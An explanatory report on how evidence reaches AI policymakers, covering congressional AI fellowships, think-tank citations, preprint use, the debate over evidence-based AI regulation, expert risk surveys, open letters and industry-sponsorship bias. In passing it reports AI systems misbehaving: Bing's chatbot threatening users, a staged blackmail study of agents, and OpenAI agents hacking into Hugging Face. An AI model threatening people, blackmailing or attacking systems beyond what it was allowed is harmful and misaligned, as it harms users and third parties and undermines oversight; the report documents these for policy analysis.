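Few people in Congress are equipped to challenge what companies tell them. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as of October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first. In other offices, a staff member handles AI along with several other subjects. Committee staff provide most of the technical knowledge, writing briefings that each legislator's own staff adapt to the legislator's priorities.

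The majority party hires most committee staff, so an election can change who selects the evidence. Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January.

Nonprofits fill part of the gap. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets them pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known programme for AI. It trains technical experts, helps them find a host and funds them for one or two years. Horizon now pays fellows from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year.

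*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) drew attention to the programme in Politico. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now. Lazzaro wrote that Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had such a fellow, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

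Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, gave its side in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies. He described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as "really hands-off" from the beginning, and gave examples of fellows' work unrelated to AI catastrophe, such as auditing AI tools for equity.

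Open Philanthropy was more involved in the early days than "hands-off" suggests. It called the programme "our Technology Policy Fellowship" when it introduced the first 15 fellows, and it recommended $2,869,940 for that group. Zwetsloot says the foundation incubated the project, which he ran independently, until Horizon could become a separate organisation with several donors.

The argument resumed in November 2025 with the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Tim Stretton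 of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". The newspaper also found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Stretton is right about the conflict of interest, since a reasonable outsider would expect a funder's concerns to have some influence on the people it pays for. Calling the funder "the AI industry" is less accurate. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, but the chip controls that the Examiner complains about limit what American companies can sell. Neither article identifies a clause or a vote that a fellow changed.

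Horizon's rules, like the firewall that the Tarbell Center describes for its journalists, are meant to stop donors from giving orders. But the programme may still attract people who already share the donors' worries. An office could partly address this by disclosing which outside body paid anyone who worked on a bill, and whether that person had recently worked for a developer. Hiring more permanent staff would help more, and Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves".

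### Think tanks

Think tanks probably supply more research to government than fellows do. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traces what 231 think tanks and more than 100 government bodies cited, using a database of about 1.8 million American policy documents from 1998 to September 2021. It calls a document "science-based" if it cites at least one scientific publication, which is a low bar. Preprints could count as publications, so a "science-based" document may cite no peer-reviewed research.

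When government bodies cited science-based documents by other organisations, they cited think tanks more than any other source. This was especially true of Congress. When they cited documents without science, they mostly cited other government bodies.

Kim and colleagues examined 33,336 House and 15,816 Senate committee documents and found that committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones when Republicans did. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones.

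Documents that cited science were less partisan, especially if they cited influential papers. Left and right both cited more work from think tanks that Kim and colleagues classed as non-ideological, such as RAND, but this doesn't mean they were reading each other's work. The correlation also doesn't show that science reduces partisanship, because less divisive subjects may attract more research.

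None of these findings is about AI, and the data end more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The general pattern may well hold for AI, but Kim and colleagues judged whether a think tank was "non-ideological" mainly by whether it leaned left or right. People who disagree about catastrophic AI risk don't divide neatly that way, so an official can't get a neutral view of that risk just by choosing a think tank without a party leaning. RAND has hosted Horizon fellows, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action.

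### Preprints in AI policy research

The academic papers that think tanks and officials read often themselves depend on preprints. In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2015 to 2024 matching the words "AI" and "policy". They found more than 6,000 papers each for the United States and Europe and over 1,000 for South Korea, then calculated how many cited at least one paper on arXiv.

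| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| 2020 | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| 2021 | 44% | 31% | 41% |
| 2023 | 50% | 41% | 45% |
| 2024 | 38% | 38% | 42% |

Suh and colleagues attribute the American increases partly to the pandemic and ChatGPT, the European ones to open-science programmes, and the South Korean ones to an early national strategy. They ran no statistical tests, and the figures don't really support these explanations. South Korea's supposedly steady growth included a jump from 25% to 41% in one year, and the rate fell in all three places in 2024, after ChatGPT had become famous. The paper's text gives Europe's 2024 rate as 48%, but its own counts, 633 of 1,647 papers, work out at 38%.

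The search terms are a bigger problem. In machine learning, "policy" also means the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so the search probably caught many technical papers unrelated to government. Researchers also often cite the arXiv copy of a paper that has since passed peer review. These rates therefore measure how common arXiv is in the academic literature around AI, and are a poor measure of how much unreviewed evidence policymakers use.

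Suh and colleagues give examples of what official documents cite, but no counts. They report that the American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and South Korea's AI ethics guidelines cite preprints, while the European Union still relies heavily on peer-reviewed work in its regulatory texts.

### The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy

Some governments now employ scientists who can read AI safety research and run their own tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists AI institutes in Canada, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States as of February 2025. Such an institute can tell a minister what a study found, but whether the finding is strong enough to justify a law is a political question, and researchers disagree about it too.

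California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, in 2024, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Ted Lieu, who co-chaired the House's AI task force, had said he was "freaked out" by frontier models, but told Politico that fear wasn't enough reason to legislate: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

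That year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They were particularly concerned with marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted action in the meantime, and called for more research on risk, incident reporting, monitoring, and a blueprint that would match possible policies to different conditions in society.

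The blueprint has merit because if officials agree in advance which findings would justify which rules, nobody can quietly raise the standard once the findings arrive. Casper and colleagues, however, call the paper's milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague".

Their main argument is that the available evidence is a biased sample of what there is to know. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers measure what is easy to measure. And a disaster that hasn't happened yet leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine successful flights before it exploded. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore be slowest to act on risks that companies hide or that nobody has yet seen.

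Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part, while the United States had adopted only one, its AI Safety Institute.

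Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which stressed doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect because the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. By 1965 there was a great deal of evidence that smoking kills. Much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk doesn't exist yet, and an honest sceptic can point that out. They also use the example of the ozone layer, which is a closer parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it.

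The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both recommend incident reporting and more research, and both accept that severe restrictions need better evidence than a paperwork requirement does. The papers differ mainly on what governments should compel companies to do now. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on this, because a company has little reason to volunteer the evidence that would justify regulating it. But they dismiss the burden too easily. They call the risk of requiring some companies to do needless paperwork "practically negligible", but don't estimate what all 15 measures would cost a small developer or how many officials would be needed to read the results.

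### Five undisclosed affiliations

Casper and colleagues also complain that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* didn't disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. Between them, the other four had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. AI regulation could affect all of these companies.

The first version of the article had no note about this. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities and were giving only their personal views, but it didn't name the people or the companies. Casper and colleagues still counted the ties as undisclosed. They were right to, because a legislator who reads that "several authors" have other affiliations can't tell that one of them helps to run AI research at Meta.

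These ties weren't secret, since founders of well-known companies are easy to look up. But a busy staff member won't look up seventeen people, and the article recommended caution in regulating the industry in which five of its authors worked. That is a reason to read the argument more critically, though it doesn't make it wrong. The other twelve authors faced no such complaint, and the incident reports and monitoring that the article recommends would burden companies.

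The same standard applies to the critics. Casper and colleagues thank nine people in their acknowledgements but mention no funders there. Readers of a paper that calls for regulation have just as much reason to want a funding statement, even one that only says there was no outside money.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than researchers can study it. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but harm may occur while they wait for strong evidence.

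In the United States, Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act at the end of June 2026. It would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October, Irwin described Moran's bill as the only legislation so far that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack.

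Suppose that Congress had considered such a law a year earlier. Legislators would have had staged tests like the blackmail study, and critics could fairly have said that these didn't show what agents do in real use. A simple calculation helps to show how much evidence they would have needed. Let C be the cost of a rule, L the loss from a serious incident, and r the share of that loss the rule would prevent. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of an incident is higher than

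C ÷ (r × L)

In an invented example, a reporting law costs $20 million and would prevent a tenth of a $5 billion loss. The law is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. A licensing law that costs $1 billion and would prevent half of the same loss has a threshold of 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. An official who puts the probability at 10% should support the first law and oppose the second. No single standard of evidence suits both laws, and Casper and colleagues make roughly this argument about process and substantive rules. The calculation understates the value of the reporting law, because the reports would also improve the next estimate of the probability.

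If no agent had attacked anyone, the reporting law would have made companies file some pointless reports, and Congress could have repealed it. The licensing law might have kept useful products from ever appearing, and nobody could have measured that loss. Congress got much better evidence by waiting, but only because an agent attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to reveal it. A reporting law matters most for incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet, and those may not become public for a long time if legislators wait.

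The formula is much less helpful for the worst risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. If L is the death of everyone, the threshold is so low that almost any rule would pass, including a harmful one. But officials who refuse to name a probability still have to decide whether to act, and doing nothing also relies on an assumption about how likely the catastrophe is.

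The Hugging Face attack changed the debate. In September 2026, House members from both parties urged their leaders to act on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). In October, Moran told Irwin that he was considering a proposal from two Democrats. It combines parts of his reporting bill with parts of another bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models.

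## What do expert surveys and open letters show about agreement on AI risk?

People who can't judge a study themselves often ask what most experts think. Reporters and politicians use the word "consensus" for three different things: a survey result, the signatures on an open letter, and a text that a panel has agreed on.

In a survey, researchers ask the same questions of a defined group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences. If enough people reply, the results show how many hold each view. An open letter shows only that its signatories endorse the text. It can disprove the claim that no serious scientist holds a view, but it can't show how common the view is, because nobody counts the people who read the letter and declined to sign. A panel's report shows what all its members could accept after debate, which may be much milder than what many of them believe.

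Surveys, open letters and panels record what people believe about AI risk, and those beliefs may be wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Each estimate depends on a person's own assumptions about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero, so the average of their estimates would not represent either view.

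### The largest survey

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. Their answers are now three years old and predate all the models in the blackmail study, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think today.

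For one question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. But 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. A reporter could accurately write that most AI researchers were optimistic, or that more than a third saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but readers need both facts.

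Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly, in three versions. Each respondent saw only one.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

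Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a higher mean probability than the group asked about extinction from AI in general, and its median was twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The format of the question had an even larger effect, as the mean for extremely bad outcomes was only 9% when respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes.

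The loss-of-control question in the survey's 2022 edition also had a median answer of 10%. This result led to the often-repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction, but only 162 people had answered the question.

Wording affected the forecasts of AI progress too. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked others about every occupation, the date moved to 2116. The researchers don't know why. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. A news story that gives a percentage from such a survey should therefore include the question.

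In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. The survey's definition of that research was broad enough to include work on making algorithms easier to interpret, which someone with no fear of extinction could easily support.

### The people who didn't answer

The 85% who didn't reply are a bigger problem than the wording. If 15% of the people invited to a survey respond and 40% of them hold some view, the respondents who hold it make up 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.40). The view's overall share could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the nonrespondents hold it, to 91%, if all of them do. The usual margin for chance variation on the 38% figure is only about 2 points either way. Inviting more people would reduce that margin, but it wouldn't narrow the range from 6% to 91% unless a larger proportion replied.

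Neither extreme is likely. Either one would require the people who ignored the email to be unanimous, on a subject that divided those who answered. Let *q* be the share of non-respondents who hold the view. The overall share is then

0.06 + 0.85*q*

If non-respondents hold the view half as often as respondents, *q* is 20% and the overall share is 23%. If they hold it one and a half times as often, *q* is 60% and the overall share is 57%. The range is still wide, so it matters why people replied.

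Grace and colleagues took sensible precautions against response bias. They described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. They offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment brought in more replies. They also looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much. These checks can't rule it out, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't respond. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates, so if such people were also more likely to respond, the published figures are too high.

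Nonresponse bias is a greater danger in Field's survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses, about 10%. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere between 8% and 98%. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

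### Who counts as an expert?

Field wanted to know why experts disagree, and compared the answers of people in different jobs. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
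| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

A survey of these academics alone would find that experts lean slightly towards calling the risks overstated. If safety researchers made up half the sample, the average would fall to 2.42 and the headline finding would reverse, even if everyone's views stayed the same.

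The groups are tiny, however. Field's percentages for respondents' jobs fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which would make eight of them safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that also funded the study, and they may hold stronger views than safety researchers elsewhere.

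Field describes two groups of experts, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

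Sceptics may simply not have heard the case for AI risk, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing this term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about technology by a well-known author, and their opinions hardly changed. One short text is a weak test, but the result gives little support to this explanation.

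Forecasting panels choose their experts differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a panel of experts that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and compares them with the public and with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives results from April and May, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That question is much milder than one about extinction, and the answers don't show that a majority dismissed catastrophic risk.

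The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responds. In mid-2025, panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 meant a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for its expert panel as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate them. They are also forecasts of what panellists will say,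 which may lag behind what AI can do. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, needed revision after readers found an error in how it had presented another question of this type.

The experts' forecasts may also be too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

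*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed on the same best guess. The great majority of forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. A reporter who interviews only chief executives will therefore hear a minority view, though it may turn out to be right.

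Company staff differ even more from the public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of responding Anthropic employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the survey reached 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff may expect more because they see more of the technology than almost anyone, or because people who expect great things of AI are more likely to take a job there. The survey can't separate the two explanations. Its published key findings concern capabilities and work, so they don't show how many of the staff fear a catastrophe.

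Journalists seldom explain which AI insiders they mean. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said in September that many people building AI "worry it could severely damage or destroy humanity". A year earlier, the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs science research at the Pew Research Center, about surveys that found AI experts far more optimistic than the American public. Both accounts can be true, since one person can expect large benefits and also fear disaster. But "many" is vague, and readers can't tell how much the worried group overlaps with the experts surveyed.

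In a small expert panel, one person's answer can also change the results noticeably. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. If one of the eight experts changes their mind, the percentage of experts who hold a view can move by 12.5 points. METR chose specialists in forecasting AI, which suited a survey about the effects of faster AI progress. A journalist who wants to know whether a model could help make a virus needs biologists, and would learn little from the surveys discussed here.

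### Two open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk gives no probability and recommends no policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, and so could supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development. Its brevity made it easy to sign but left journalists to interpret what the signatories meant. The New York Times headline was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". This summarized the alarm fairly, but it presented a statement about priorities as a claim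 about the technology, and it mentioned industry leaders but not the scientists who had also signed.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied that the greater danger came from people who would use AI to gather wealth and power. They objected to the letter's priorities, and the number of scientists who signed it didn't address that objection. The letter did make it hard to claim that only cranks worry about extinction.

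The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the three company heads didn't. Other signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. News reports often led with the celebrities. Their signatures show that the worry has spread beyond computer science, but don't add to the scientific evidence.

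Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into policy. His objection is fair, because if a ban lasts until scientists reach a consensus, someone has to decide when they have reached it, and signatures can't settle that.

Famous signatories don't necessarily represent the views of their field, either. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Opinion may have shifted since then, but a new open letter wouldn't show whether it had.

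### Should NeurIPS organise a consensus?

Bommasani (2025), who also led the disputed article on evidence-based policy, proposes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the largest AI conference take on the task of establishing what experts agree the evidence shows. The paper separates this task from generating evidence, which researchers do, and gathering it, which synthesis reports do. At the time of writing, Bommasani knew of no established process for establishing expert agreement in AI policy. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI.

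The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors seek agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they can record dissent. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

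Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start small. It could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to settle disputed questions, or hold debates and survey researchers before and after the conference. Two questions would make good test cases. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which methods qualify. They also disagree about whether the amount of computation used in training should determine which models the law covers. Computation is fairly easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to danger.

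Bommasani expects many researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on regulation and that choosing a reliable test is a scientific question even when a law depends on the answer. This argument is convincing for tests but less so for thresholds, because deciding how many harmless models a law may burden to catch one dangerous model is a political choice.

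Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too, and that opponents can often agree on what to measure. For example, people who dispute how dangerous it is to release a model openly may still accept marginal risk as the right measure. Such agreement would help officials, as long as nobody reports it as agreement about the size of the danger.

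Industry influence is harder to deal with. Bommasani acknowledges that companies fund NeurIPS, send many of its attendees and have people in its leadership, but thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. Peer review can replace a conflicted reviewer, but a conference that depends on industry money can't replace itself. It would instead need to publish the ties of everyone who drafted a statement and probably keep developers' employees out of the final decision. Excluding them would also exclude some of the people who know the most about frontier models.

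Seeking agreement can also distort the result. Critics of the IPCC say that its reports emphasise expected outcomes, for which scientists can agree on a number, and play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a NeurIPS statement might include little about extinction, and readers could mistake that for reassurance. Publishing a survey alongside the statement, with the exact questions and the response rate, would show them how many researchers were worried and how many had declined to answer.

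## Do ties to AI developers change findings, or only how far they are trusted?

A tie to an AI developer can make a study less accurate, and knowing about the tie can make people trust the study less. Either can happen without the other, since a funder can skew research without readers learning who paid for it, and readers can dismiss a sound experiment because a company was involved. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from medicine, where companies have funded research for decades and most trial reports name the funder.

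### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best measurement is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network of researchers who summarise medical evidence. It pools 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

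| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would favour a product if 50 of 100 other studies did. Cochrane grades the evidence for that figure as moderate and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

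The usual quality checks don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies randomized patients and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). If companies do bias their trials, they must use methods that a standard checklist misses, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative.

It is harder to say how far a reader should discount a sponsored result. Suppose that half of the drugs that reach a trial work, and that independent trials favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Then 80% of the drugs they favour work. At a ratio of 1.27, sponsored trials would favour about 64% of all drugs tested instead of 50%. If all the extra favourable results went to useless drugs, a favourable result would be right only 63% of the time. But if the companies had picked better drugs to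 test, it would be right 91% of the time. The Cochrane reviewers conclude that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, and they are probably right, but their comparison can't rule out that companies choose better drugs to test.

The pattern continued in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

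Industry funding doesn't always bias results in the funder's favour. In animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, studies without industry funding reported larger benefits than sponsored ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. One possible reason is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so they can lose money if a study overstates a drug's benefits. An AI developer may likewise care more about accuracy in a private test than in one it publishes at launch. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored statin studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

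### How a company can shape research without faking it

Outright fraud is rare and risky, and a company seldom needs it to influence research. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe subtler methods, with examples mostly from social media. They argue for stricter rules, and their examples show what can happen but not how often.

A company can influence which topics researchers study by funding people whose interests and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. Drug companies once supported heart researchers whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe and effective, and those researchers often became prominent. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. That link may well be real, but research on it draws attention away from sugar.

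Control of data matters more in technology than in most industries. Outside academics waited almost two years for a large dataset that Meta had promised them through a programme called Social Science One. After several papers had come out, it emerged that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta did this on purpose. During another collaboration, a study of the 2020 American election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The journals' reviewers didn't know about them. Outsiders who test an unreleased AI model have a similar problem, because only the developer knows whether customers will get the same version.

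Companies also choose what to publish. Suppose a company tries ten safety measures, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company publishes only that result, the paper can report it accurately and still mislead. Leaks suggest that some companies hold back bad news. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had hidden research on risks to children, while Meta said that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy.

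Interpretation leaves room for bias even when the data are complete. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. In an internal study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted 10%. In the election collaboration, votes for Donald Trump fell 2.6% among people who left the platform. Chance alone would produce an effect that large 1.5% of the time, but this figure rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of effects tested. The researchers therefore called the fall not significant, although it would have met the 10% standard. The correction was good practice, and different teams can have different conventions. But when several standards are defensible, a company can pick the one that suits it.

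The last opportunity comes when a paper reaches a journal, because the editor and reviewers may have ties of their own.

### Hidden ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to count such ties. Their sample was 295 articles on social media, with 1,210 authors, from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. They searched publication records and companies' lists of grants and fellowships for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written a paper with their staff. They checked every funding and employment link by hand, and counted only links within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

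| What they counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers that revealed a company tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Papers with at least one author who had a recent tie | 49% |
| Papers with an academic editor who had a recent tie (of those with an academic editor) | 35% |
| Named reviewers who had a recent tie | 30% |

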